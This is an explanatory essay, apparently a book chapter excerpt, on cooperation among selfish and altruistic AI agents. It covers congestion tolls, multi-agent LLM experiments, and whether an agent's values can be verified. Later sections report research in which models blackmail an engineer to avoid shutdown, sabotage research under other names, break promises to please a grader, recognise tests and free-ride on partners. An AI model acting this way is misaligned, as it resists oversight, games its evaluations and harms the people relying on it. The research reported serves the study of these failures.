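| 50% | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| 75% | 50 | 30 | 45 |
| 100% | 45 | – | 45 |

When cars are altruistic, every owner has a reason to switch to a selfish one. The switch saves 15 minutes when everyone else's car is altruistic and 30 minutes when half are. A marginal-cost toll removes this incentive, because travel time plus the toll then adds up to the equivalent of an hour on either road.

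### Why owners may stop choosing altruists

One car barely affects traffic, so an owner can treat the trip times in the table as fixed. The selfish car is faster in every mixture. If owners care only about their own time, they will keep switching to selfish cars until no altruistic ones are left. Everyone then travels for an hour, 15 minutes more than when all the cars were altruistic.

The replicator equation, a standard model of imitation, describes how quickly this happens. If a is the share of altruists and D is the time in hours that a selfish driver saves compared with an altruist, the share changes at the rate

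−a · (1 − a) · D

On these roads, D equals a when altruists are a minority and 1/(4a) when they are a majority. The altruists' share takes about 6 units of time to fall from 90% to 50%, another 10 to reach 10% and another 92 to reach 1%. The decline slows because a few altruists free up little space, so selfish drivers gain little from them. A planner who watches only total delay won't notice the decline until altruists are in the minority, because the total stays at its minimum until then.

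Owners have less reason to switch to selfish cars if all cars are only partly altruistic. An altruism level of 1/4 in every car removes 64% of the avoidable delay. An owner who then switches to a selfish car saves only 2.4 minutes per trip, compared with 15 under full altruism, so many might not bother.

### What one defector can do

A single defector can ruin the fishery that Huang and colleagues simulated, and the defector gains more than the other agents because it has no other exploiters to compete with.

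Suppose one of the five agents takes 20 tons a month and the other four keep to the sustainable 10. The lake starts with 100 tons, recovers to only 80 after the first month and 40 after the second, and runs out in the third. If the agents split the last 40 tons in proportion to what they tried to take, the defector catches 53 tons in total and each of the others catches 27. If all five had kept to 10 tons a month, each would have caught 120 tons over a year.

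The four cooperators could save the lake by cutting their catches to 7.5 tons each. If they care only about the group's total, they should do this, because it keeps the total at 600 tons. The defector would then catch 240 tons over the year and each cooperator 90. As on the roads, the altruists would keep the system efficient by giving up part of their own share.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a dilemma in which six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. A player's fair share is 2 units per round.

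Groups of six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Qwen agent usually paid its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, which leaves the pool at 118, short of the target, if the others pay exactly their shares. If p is 0.9, the Qwen agent can then expect to keep 2.2 units and its partners 2 each, whereas everyone would have kept 20 if it had made the last payment.

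This was probably not calculated exploitation, because in games among its own copies, Qwen skipped the last payment equally often whether or not the group needed it.

Contributing extra can protect a group from such a partner. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 contributed more than their fair share, which mostly made up for the Qwen agent's shortfall. But this generosity also invites free-riding. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units over the game when grouped with five Grok agents, instead of its usual 20 or so.

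### A cooperative minority

A few committed cooperators can also improve how the others behave. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 108 public goods games with ten agents each. In every round, agents chose what share of their wealth to contribute. The pot was tripled and split equally, so each token returned 0.3 tokens to its contributor. Each group had zero, one or two "anchors" programmed to contribute everything they had. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 controlled the other agents.

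Without anchors, contributions started at about 55% of wealth and fell by roughly 3 percentage points per round. One anchor almost stopped the decline, and with two, contributions rose slightly. These figures exclude the anchors' own contributions. Making each agent's contribution public helped about as much as adding one anchor.

This improvement came at the anchors' expense. If two anchors each contribute all 10 of their tokens in the first round and the other eight agents contribute 55% of theirs, each anchor ends the round with 19.2 tokens and each of the others with 23.7.

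Hu and colleagues conclude that the other agents were free-riding, because with anchors present they contributed less relative to what they expected from the group. This measure is partly misleading, because anchors raise the group average. If all the ordinary agents contributed 50%, two anchors would raise the average among an agent's nine partners to 61%. An agent that contributed as much as its ordinary partners would then look like a free-rider.

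The stronger evidence against a lasting change comes from an eleventh round, in which each agent played once with nine strangers and no anchors. Agents that had played with anchors generally contributed no more than those that had not. GPT-4.1 was an exception, but only after games with two anchors and public contributions. These anchors could only set an example, whereas the aligned agent in Hsing and colleagues' experiment could talk to the others.

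### Does imitation always favor selfish agents?

Huynh and colleagues also simulated which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of six, all agents play in the same group, and the one that contributes least earns most, so Qwen became the most common model. When p was 0.9, groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% with models chosen at random.

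In a simulated population of 30 agents that formed random groups of six, imitation favored Gemini at moderate and high risk. A Qwen agent still earned more than the partners it let down, but Gemini agents in successful groups could earn even more. This result did not hold when agents responded only weakly to differences in earnings, or when the simulation left out one of the models.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead varied group size. They told Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to be either selfish or collective and had them write strategies as code. Each of 512 simulated users then chose a model and an attitude, tending to copy users whose agents earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible group total and 100% at the highest.

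| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Small groups help because some of them contain only cooperators by chance, and these groups do well enough for others to copy them. If half of the population is collective, on average one in 16 random groups of four has no selfish member, while a group of 64 almost always has at least one. In the public goods game, a contributor also gets back half of each unit they contribute in a group of four, but only 3% in a group of 64.

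Cooperation is most likely when agents meet in small groups within a large population, but a busy road or a public software service is closer to one enormous group. The simulation also assumes that users care only about earnings, and it leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs.

### Conditional cooperation and exclusion

Altruists could protect themselves by cooperating only while others do, but this is hard on a road where drivers are anonymous. Suppose the cooperative drivers in Pigou's example take turns, with half of them on the long road at any time, but all move to the short road if it ever carries more than 55% of the traffic. If a share s of drivers is selfish, the short road carries (1 + s)/2 of the traffic, so cooperation ends once more than 10% of drivers are selfish. Until then, every selfish driver saves time, and no single driver's switch is likely to end the arrangement.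 The threat therefore deters almost nobody, and carrying it out punishes the cooperators too.

Many of the collective strategies in Willis and colleagues' simulation were conditional too. In the public goods game, the ones Claude and GPT wrote resembled a simple rule: cooperate if at least one of three partners just cooperated. Agents could see how many others cooperated, but not which ones. In groups of 64, the selfish strategies still took over.

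Cooperators do better if they can direct their response at the defector. To do this, they need a record of each agent's conduct and a lasting identity for each agent, so that a banned defector can't return under a new name. They don't need to know the defector's motives. The fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), for example, shows agents one another's previous harvests and a list of banned agents. If a group banned a member who took 20 tons in the first month, that member would end the year with 20 tons instead of 120.

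Sometimes an agent has to judge a partner before seeing what it does. How accurate does that judgment need to be? Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from *CoopEval*, with 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. Conditional cooperators make up a share a of the population and cooperate only with partners that pass some test. Other conditional cooperators pass with probability q, and defectors pass with probability e. If agents meet at random, the average payoffs are

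conditional cooperator: 1 + a(q + e) − e

defector: 1 + 2ae

The cooperators earn more than defectors when a > e/(q − e), where a is the cooperators' share of the population and q and e are the probabilities that a cooperator and a defector pass the test. The test can be imperfect, but a weaker test requires a larger share of cooperators. If it passes 90% of cooperators and 10% of defectors, cooperators earn more once they make up more than an eighth of the population. If it passes 70% and 30%, they need to make up more than three quarters. If cooperators are less than twice as likely to pass as defectors, they never earn more by cooperating conditionally in this game.

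Language models can rely too much on such tests. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was to them, from 0% to 100%, before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated once similarity reached a level between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80% and fell back to zero at higher levels.

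Gemini 3 Flash and Claude also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so a selfish agent might win their cooperation by displaying a high score. Similarity was much less effective at encouraging cooperation in games with more than two players. Even a genuine score measures only how similar two agents are, and proving what an agent values is harder.

### A fleet that looks after its own

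An agent can also limit its altruism to members of its own group. Suppose one company's cars make up half the traffic on Pigou's roads. Each company car counts the delay it causes the company's other cars but ignores the delay it causes anyone else. The other drivers are selfish and all take the short road.

If a share y of all traffic consists of fleet cars on the short road, the delay there is 1/2 + y. A fleet car on that road also slows the rest of the fleet by y, so it perceives a cost of

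1/2 + 2y

This equals the hour on the long road when y = 1/4, so the fleet sends half of its cars down each road. The short road then carries three quarters of all traffic. Total delay is (3/4)² + 1/4 = 0.8125, compared with 0.75 at the optimum and 1 if everyone is selfish.

Altruism limited to the fleet removes three quarters of the avoidable delay, and fleet members share in the saving. Fleet cars average 52.5 minutes and selfish drivers take 45. If the fleet were altruistic toward everyone, its cars would take 60 minutes and selfish drivers 30. An owner who leaves the fleet for a selfish car therefore saves 7.5 minutes under limited altruism, compared with 30 under full altruism, which makes limited altruism easier to sustain.

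Altruism limited to one group achieves less when the group is smaller. If k equal fleets carry all the traffic, each car takes into account only 1/k of the harm it does, as if it had an altruism level of 1/k toward everyone. Two fleets remove 89% of the avoidable delay, but ten remove only 33%.

Outsiders benefit here because the fleet clears space on the short road to benefit its own cars. When the fleet's interests conflict with those of outsiders, a fleet car would delay ten strangers by a minute each to save another fleet car two minutes.

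### Do language models favor their own kind?

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) assigned agents to teams with arbitrary names and had them divide ten points between a teammate and a member of another team. The table shows favoritism as the extra points given to the teammate. The first two columns show the effect of team labels alone, first without and then with an option for agents to keep points for themselves. The last column shows how much ten earlier rounds of play added to favoritism when agents could keep points.

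| Model | Label, nothing to keep | Label, can keep points | Added by history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Labels mattered much less when being generous meant giving something up. Most of the remaining favoritism came from what agents had seen their teams do. When Chen replaced the real history with one in which teams treated each other equally, favoritism almost disappeared in all 15 OpenAI models tested. It reversed when the history showed an agent's own team favoring the other side. GPT-6 Astra split points evenly after real games, but even it took sides after reading a scripted history of divided teams.

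These teams were arbitrary, so the results don't show whether models favor copies of themselves. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. In its experiments, 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families, each made up of copies of one model, played games where the whole group had to agree on a leader or on whom to remove. Agents that could see family labels formed factions based on them, even when the labels were false. Without labels, agents did not group with their own copies. Showing the labels reduced the success rate from 96% to 81% and increased token use by 55%.

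A related bias affects whose answers models accept. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models conformed to the majority 13.3% of the time when its members had no stated identity, and 17.4% of the time when they were identified as other AIs rather than humans. The rate was 16.4% when the majority came from the same model family, but that increase was not statistically significant.

The cooperation with similar partners that Kundu and colleagues observed may reflect self-interest rather than favoritism. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the group's welfare. It more often included the argument that a similar partner would probably make the same choice, so cooperating would earn the model more.

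Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model identities from the agents but not from the system's operator. Agents can still cooperate conditionally by relying on lasting pseudonyms and records of past conduct. When Chen gave agents a choice between a stingy teammate and a generous outsider, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favored the outsider, while the four smallest favored the teammate.

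## Whether anyone can check what an agent values

A toll collector needs a record of what an agent did, but anyone who relies on an agent's concern for others has to know what it will do in new situations. Past behavior is only partial evidence of this, because agents with different motives can act alike for a long time.

Some agents' values are easy to check. If a car's routing program multiplies the delay it causes others by a number α, an inspector can read α. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, none of which is its altruism level, so an inspector has to infer that level from the model's choices, internal activity, instructions or training.

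### Inferring the weight from choices

On Pigou's two roads, each choice a car makes limits what its altruism level α could be. The car compares (1 + α) · x on the short road, where x is that road's share of the traffic, with 1 on the long road. If it takes the long road when the short one carries 80% of the traffic, α is at least 1/4. If it takes the short road when that road carries 60%, α is at most 2/3. Every level from 1/4 to 2/3 fits both choices, but a population at 1/4 removes 64% of the avoidable delay, while one at 2/3 removes 96%.

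Real agents are also inconsistent, so an estimate has to separate concern for others from noise. Huang and colleagues fit two numbers at once: the prosociality weight λ and a consistency parameter β, which is higher when the agent more reliably picks the option it values most. Suppose cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3, so the group's total rises by 2. In this kind of model, the odds that the agent cooperates are

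exp[β · (2λ − 1)]

If the agent cooperates 73% of the time, very different pairs of numbers fit that rate. A second game, in which the partner gains only 2, helps tell those pairs apart.

| λ | β | Cooperation if partner gains 3 | Cooperation if partner gains 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 73% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 5.5 | 0.1 | 73% | 61% |

Even the second game barely separates high values of λ. An agent with a λ of 11 and a β just under 0.05 would cooperate 73% and 62% of the time, almost the same as the agent in the last row. This is why the estimate of λ for GPT-4o, the one clearly prosocial model, has an interval of 3.28 to 10. That interval corresponds to altruism levels of only 0.77 to 0.91, so the uncertainty matters less than it appears.

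A bigger problem is that the formula may describe the wrong motive. An agent might cooperate because it expects its partner to do the same, or because it promised to. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) allows for several explanations by having a language model write many short Python programs that could each account for the observed behavior. Preferring shorter programs is a sensible way to predict what an agent will do next, but it does little to separate "give way when the road is crowded" from "give way when somebody is keeping a log". The two rules are about equally short and fit the same log.

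### Changing the wording

An agent that gives other people's losses a fixed weight, λ, should make the same choice in a story about fishing as in a story about servers if the payoffs are the same. An inspector can test this by changing the setting, names, units and order of the options. If the agent's choices change too, a λ estimated from one version isn't a reliable guide to the others.

Changing only an AI model's name can change how it behaves. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional situation where it could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. Their explanation is that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that under other names the model partly fell back on how AIs behave in the text it first learned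 from. This matters because companies often sell other developers' models under their own product names.

Passing many reworded tests is still useful evidence. If an agent passes all of 300 varied tests, its failure rate in situations drawn from the same pool is probably below 1%. But an agent that makes a million choices a day could still fail nearly 10,000 times a day, and the tests don't cover situations outside the pool. Some models also recognize tests, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows transcripts in which a model sided with users because it expected a grader to reward that.

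### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from its internal activity, but they disagree about how readable that activity is. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took such cases as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of this confusion came from fixable flaws in early models, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) finds Goodfire's evidence impressive but notes that outsiders don't know whether the techniques work on the leading labs' unpublished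 designs.

Teams at two of those labs have chosen narrower goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering toward practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, partly because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. An inspector who reads only a model's written reasoning will therefore miss more of its thinking.

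The narrower tools can already detect some things that resemble motives. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes which training tasks are easy to cheat on. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of its grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training, so the representation was influencing its behavior.

A similar experiment might find that a model represents other agents' losses and that this representation affects its choices. To determine how altruistic the model is, the inspector would still have to measure how much the representation shifts those choices, and whether it does so equally in traffic, negotiations and code reviews.

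### Reading the prompt

Huang and colleagues point out that a partner could easily verify a prosocial instruction in an agent's prompt. They also suggest that agents could check one another's source code before working together.

Reading an agent's prompt is probably the easiest check, but a prompt is evidence only of what the owner asked for, and models differ in how closely they follow the same request. A later instruction might also override it. The partner also needs some proof that the prompt it reads is the one the agent is running on.

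### Program equilibrium

Even selfish agents can cooperate if they can read each other's code. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines players who each submit a computer program to act for them. Each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other is identical to it and otherwise defects.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from *CoopEval*, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once, face no toll and have no concern for each other.

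*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) summarizes Tennenholtz's more general theorem. Programs that read each other can support any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. These outcomes include mutual defection, so the players still have to settle on the better programs.

The programs in Tennenholtz's equilibria also need identical source code to cooperate. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call these equilibria "very brittle". If one player adds a space to their program's file, both programs defect.

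Less brittle programs base their choice on what the other program does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. A program can also simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, the simulations never end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its choice. With ε = 0.05, two such programs need about 20 runs on average before one cooperates immediately, and then every program in the chain copies it. An opponent that always defects earns an average of 1 + 2ε = 1.1.

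Neural networks make all of these methods harder:

- An exact match requires the same model, prompt and tools. Two copies of Claude with instructions to serve different owners would fail it.
- A simulation requires the partner's model file and private instructions. Few companies would give these to a competitor, who could use them to rehearse ways of exploiting the agent.
- A proof would have to cover the behavior of billions of parameters, whereas FairBot's opponents are short programs.

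It is unclear whether one model could check what another values by reading its weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) asked language models to write strategies for simple video games, either as ordinary programs or directly as the weights of a small network. GPT-6 Astra was the first model whose networks scored half to two thirds as high as its programs. But those networks have only about 20,000 weights, and writing a known strategy into weights is probably easier than finding an unknown motive in a network that somebody else trained.

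Agents could instead hand a decision over to a short program and keep their weights private. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models submit such readable programs. Some of the strategies were cooperative and others deceptive, so a partner still has to read the program carefully. The program also controls only the choices it is given. If two firms' agents each submit a program that chooses "cooperate" on a software project, the agents can still write careless code afterward. Program equilibrium therefore removes the need to know an agent's values in the same cases where an enforced contract does.

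### Do trained motives carry over?

An inspector who can't read an agent's values might trust the training that produced them. Kutasov and colleagues tested how far such training carries over. They put models in fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the tests. Misbehavior on the tests fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the examples also gave ethical reasons for the good behavior. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits.

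Another set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, worked better. It reduced misbehavior on the tests as much as the largest set of test-like examples did, with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did best on a broader audit. So at least some of what a model learns from giving advice can carry over to its own actions.

A good test score can come from either kind of training, which is more worrying for an inspector. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like cases and almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Knowing the last stage of training isn't enough either, because Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which documents about intended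 behavior they were trained on beforehand.

Lindsey judged in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods generalized and others didn't. None of this work measured how much weight a model gives to a stranger's delay, so it is only indirect evidence about prosocial agents.

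Training can also teach a model to care about its grade. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that pursues the grade looks exactly like one that shares the developer's aims. Højmark and colleagues told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded task completion, while company leaders preferred honesty. A second copy was trained on documents that said the reverse. Both copies then worked on a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise.

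The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, for versions of OpenAI's o3 from two points in a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of o3's honesty depended mostly on what it predicted would earn a high score. Before using the method on o3, Højmark and colleagues tested it on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it correctly identified that authority on short Python tasks. They warn that a model may pursue a high score in one kind of task but not in another. These versions of o3 also lacked the safety training developers normally add.

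A developer could use the same method to test prosociality, teaching one copy of the model that graders reward saving strangers' time and another that they reward saving the owner's. If only the first copy takes the long road, it is doing so for the grade. A customer or partner usually couldn't run this test, because it requires retraining the model.

An agent of this kind is a problem for a builder who wants real concern for others. It may respond well to a toll if it expects the toll to reduce its score, but it would also have a strong reason to look for errors in the meter.

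### What a toll collector has to verify

Toll collectors have to verify the size of the harm, who caused it and how much each agent used.

An operator can estimate the harm on a road by comparing delays at different traffic levels. If the short road takes 30 minutes with 50% of the traffic and 36 minutes with 60%, its slope is 1 and the toll should be x. If rain on the busier day lengthened the trip to 40 minutes, the same calculation would give a slope of 1.67 and a toll that is two thirds too high. More observations would correct this error, but they would help much less with careless code, whose harm might not appear for years.

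The correct toll can also depend on who owns the car. At the best split on Pigou's roads, an independent driver on the short road should pay 1/2. Suppose half of the cars on that road belong to one fleet, which already accounts for the delay its cars cause one another. Each fleet car should then pay only 1/4, for the delay it causes outsiders. If the operator can't verify ownership, independent drivers can halve their toll by posing as a fleet. On a server that gives each account some free requests, an agent instead gains by posing as many users.

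Meters need checking too, because a provider that keeps the revenue earns more by overcounting. Users can compare a bill for requests with their own logs, but a bill for reasoning they never see is harder to check.

Even a perfect meter misses hidden effort. In Huang and colleagues' Stag Hunt with enforced contracts, the selfish agents cooperated in 98% of their visible choices, but only 32% of games reached the best total.

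### Which failures come to light sooner

Problems with a toll usually show up quickly. If the toll is too low, traffic counts show crowding within days, and if drivers evade it, the operator counts more cars than payments. The operator can detect both problems without understanding any of the agents.

A flaw in an agent's motives can stay hidden until an unusual situation exposes it. If thousands of agents run on the same model, they may all fail together. Customers then have to decide whether to keep using the model while the developer looks for the cause and retrains it.

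Tolls lose this advantage when the harm leaves no immediate record. Bills and personality tests won't reveal careless code before it fails, but an audit of some of the finished work might. In the earlier software example, an agent gains 2 by slacking beside a hard-working partner. If audits catch one in ten cases of slacking, a fine of more than 20 outweighs that gain on average. The audits would also show whether agents that their developers call prosocial work carefully when they don't expect anyone to look.

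## Whether the money that tolls collect is lost

Even a toll that works perfectly takes money from drivers, so how much they benefit can depend on where that money goes. On Pigou's two roads, the revenue from the marginal-cost toll is worth exactly as much as the time the toll saves, so drivers gain nothing if the operator wastes it. If the operator instead divides the revenue equally among all drivers, each driver's travel time plus net payment is equivalent to 45 minutes instead of 60.

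Toll money that is returned to users is only transferred from some people to others, but a toll that takes the form of extra delay or pointless computation is a loss because nobody receives what users give up.

### Giving the money back

A refund must not depend on the route. If the operator returned the tolls only to those who paid them, the toll would no longer give anyone a reason to avoid the short road.

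Refunds also affect who gains. Suppose half the drivers on Pigou's roads value an hour at $10 and the other half at $30. Without a toll, everyone travels for an hour, so the trip costs the first group $10 and the second group $30. A $5 toll on the short road moves the first group to the long road, where the trip still costs them $10. The second group now travels for half an hour and pays the toll, for a total cost of $20. All the gain goes to the people who value their time more, and they tend to have higher incomes. If everyone gets an equal refund of $2.50, the costs fall to $7.50 and $17.50, and both groups gain.

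Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021) prove in *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* that, on any nonatomic network with smooth, convex delays, some combination of tolls and refunds lowers the total cost of travel, leaves every group of users better off and does not increase wealth inequality. The refunds may vary with a person's income, value of time, origin and destination, and the proof assumes that the planner knows all of these.

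In the example with two groups, the toll would be worthwhile even if the city threw the money away, because the average cost would still fall from $20 to $15. The toll gives the short road to the people who value it most, which it can't do when everyone values time equally.

### When nobody gets the money back

Cole and colleagues study drivers who all value time equally and count the toll as part of their cost. They prove that if delays are linear and everyone has the same origin and destination, marginal-cost tolls never reduce delay plus tolls.

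On a road with traffic x and delay ax + b, the marginal-cost toll is ax, so each driver bears 2ax + b in delay and toll combined. With half as much traffic on every road, this total would be ax + b, the same as the delay at full traffic without tolls. Adding the other half of the traffic can't lower the total per trip, so drivers bear at least as much with tolls as without them.

A different toll may still help. The paper's example is a version of Braess's paradox. Two routes lead from a suburb to a city. Each has a busy road, whose delay in hours equals its share of the traffic, and a quiet road that always takes an hour. The busy road comes first on one route and last on the other. A shortcut that takes no time connects the two busy roads.

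Without tolls, everyone uses both busy roads and the shortcut, and the trip takes 2 hours. With marginal-cost tolls equivalent to half an hour on each busy road, traffic splits evenly between the two original routes. Everyone then travels for 1.5 hours and pays the equivalent of another half hour, so the total is still 2 hours.

A toll on the shortcut alone, worth half an hour of travel time, produces the same split. Anyone who took the shortcut would travel for an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, which is no better than the 1.5 hours on either original route. Nobody therefore takes the shortcut or pays the toll, and everyone's trip takes 1.5 hours instead of 2.

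Closing the shortcut would have the same effect. Cole and colleagues prove that on networks with linear delays, no set of tolls beats closing the right roads. As long as traffic keeps using the same roads, a small change in a toll changes drivers' costs in proportion to it. If lowering the toll would hurt them, raising it would help, so a toll that drivers pay is never better than the best set of closures. On Pigou's roads, closing either road leaves everyone with an hour's trip, so no toll can help unless drivers get the money back.

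Finding the best tolls or closures is also hard. With no tolls, drivers bear at most 4/3 of the lowest possible cost, and Cole and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP.

### Delays that jump suddenly

Tolls can be far more useful than closures when delays don't rise linearly with traffic. The smallest version of Cole and colleagues' example uses the same layout, but with two units of traffic. Each busy road now has no delay with up to 1.5 units and takes an hour with 2. Each quiet road takes an hour with up to half a unit and 2 hours with noticeably more.

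Without a toll, everyone takes the shortcut and travels for 2 hours. Closing the shortcut overloads the quiet roads, so the trip still takes 2 hours. With a toll worth one hour on the shortcut, half of the traffic pays it and travels without delay, while the other half splits between the two original routes and travels for an hour. Everyone's burden, counting travel time and the toll, falls from 2 hours to 1, even if the operator discards the revenue.

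The advantage can grow with the size of the network. On a network with 20 junctions, tolls can cut drivers' costs up to tenfold, and they can reach that limit even where closing roads would not help at all. These examples need delay curves that are flat and then suddenly steep, which is more plausible for an overloaded server than for a typical road.

### Charging in delay

An operator that can't collect money could slow users down instead. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga, 2012) shows that on parallel roads, this never helps if the added delays rise continuously with traffic. If the delays change the traffic pattern, at least one road gets more traffic than before, so trips on it take at least as long as they did. At equilibrium, all trips take the same time, so nobody's trip gets shorter.

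A hard limit can do better: if the operator admits only half of the traffic to Pigou's short road, the average trip takes 45 minutes and nobody pays anything. For any two parallel roads with linear delays, the best rule that adds delay in sudden steps keeps users' total delay within about 1.19 times the optimum at every level of traffic, rather than the 4/3 possible without intervention.

Somebody still has to decide who can use the short road. If drivers queue for it, the queue will grow until the wait cancels the half hour the road saves. A lottery or a rota avoids this.

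### Burning money to find out who needs a resource most

Payments can also reveal which agent values a resource most. In *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, Hartline and Roughgarden (2008) ask when this information is worth the loss if nobody receives the payments. For example, instead of paying money, an agent might have to solve a useless computational puzzle, a method that computer scientists first proposed as a defense against spam.

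Suppose two agents want the only open slot on a server. The operator could hold a second-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid, or pick a winner at random and charge nothing. The table shows how much value the agents keep under each method. The last column shows how much they would keep if they got the whole payment back and the refund didn't change their bids.

| Value of the two jobs | Free lottery | Auction, payment burned | Auction, payment returned |
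|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 and 6 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

The lottery beats the auction with burned payments unless one job is worth at least three times as much as the other. When the jobs have similar values, the auction burns most of what the winner gains.

Hartline and Roughgarden prove that a free lottery is the best method, on average, if agents' values are independent and come from the same distribution, with a hazard rate that never falls as values rise. The hazard rate measures how likely a value is to be almost exactly v, given that it is at least v. Uniform and exponential distributions have hazard rates that never fall. If the hazard rate falls as values rise, a few jobs may be worth far more than the rest, and an auction is best even though the payments are lost.

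In the worst case, with 1,024 agents competing for one slot, a lottery may achieve little more than 1/1,024 of the highest job's value. One of Hartline and Roughgarden's mechanisms combines a lottery with burned payments and always achieves at least 1/22 of that value on average. They call the loss from burning payments "relatively modest", but a guarantee of 1/22 still leaves a strong reason to use real money where possible.

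Returning the money can be difficult when there are few agents, because the refund may change their bids. If two agents split the auction revenue, the loser receives half of its own bid and so has a reason to bid more. Drexl and Kleiner (2015), in *Optimal Private Good Allocation*, drop the requirement that the resource always goes to whoever values it most, because agents may have more left after payments if it sometimes goes to someone else.

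### What tolls and subsidies cost to run

In January 2025, New York City began charging drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan. The *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* from the MTA, the region's public transport agency, lists $573.1 million in tolls through October and $105.3 million in operating expenses. Collection therefore cost about 18 cents per dollar of tolls. If the operator of Pigou's roads lost the same share of its tolls and refunded the rest, drivers would keep 82% of the saving.

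The operating expenses leave out $33.9 million spent before the toll began and $365.9 million spent on infrastructure. Together, these costs equal about eight and a half months of net revenue, so they matter less the longer the system runs.

Net revenue exceeded $550 million in the first year, according to the MTA, which uses it mainly to finance public transport rather than refund drivers. The money isn't lost if the projects are worth what they cost, but much of the benefit goes to passengers who didn't pay the toll.

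An online service that already counts and bills requests could probably add a congestion charge for much less, because it wouldn't need new cameras or a new payment system.

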